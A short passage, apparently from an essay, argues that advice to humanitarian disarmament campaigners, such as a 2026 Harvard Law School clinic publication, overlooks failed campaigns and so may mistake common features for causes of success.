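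Advice to campaigners has a similar gap. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) presents strategies for messaging, partnerships and tactics, with contributions from global campaigns, six NGOs and a think tank. Groups that never found a gatekeeper, or gave up before a government answered them, are much harder to find and interview. Studying their proposals might show that some common features of successful proposals, such as a simple message or a respected sponsor, were just as common among the failures.
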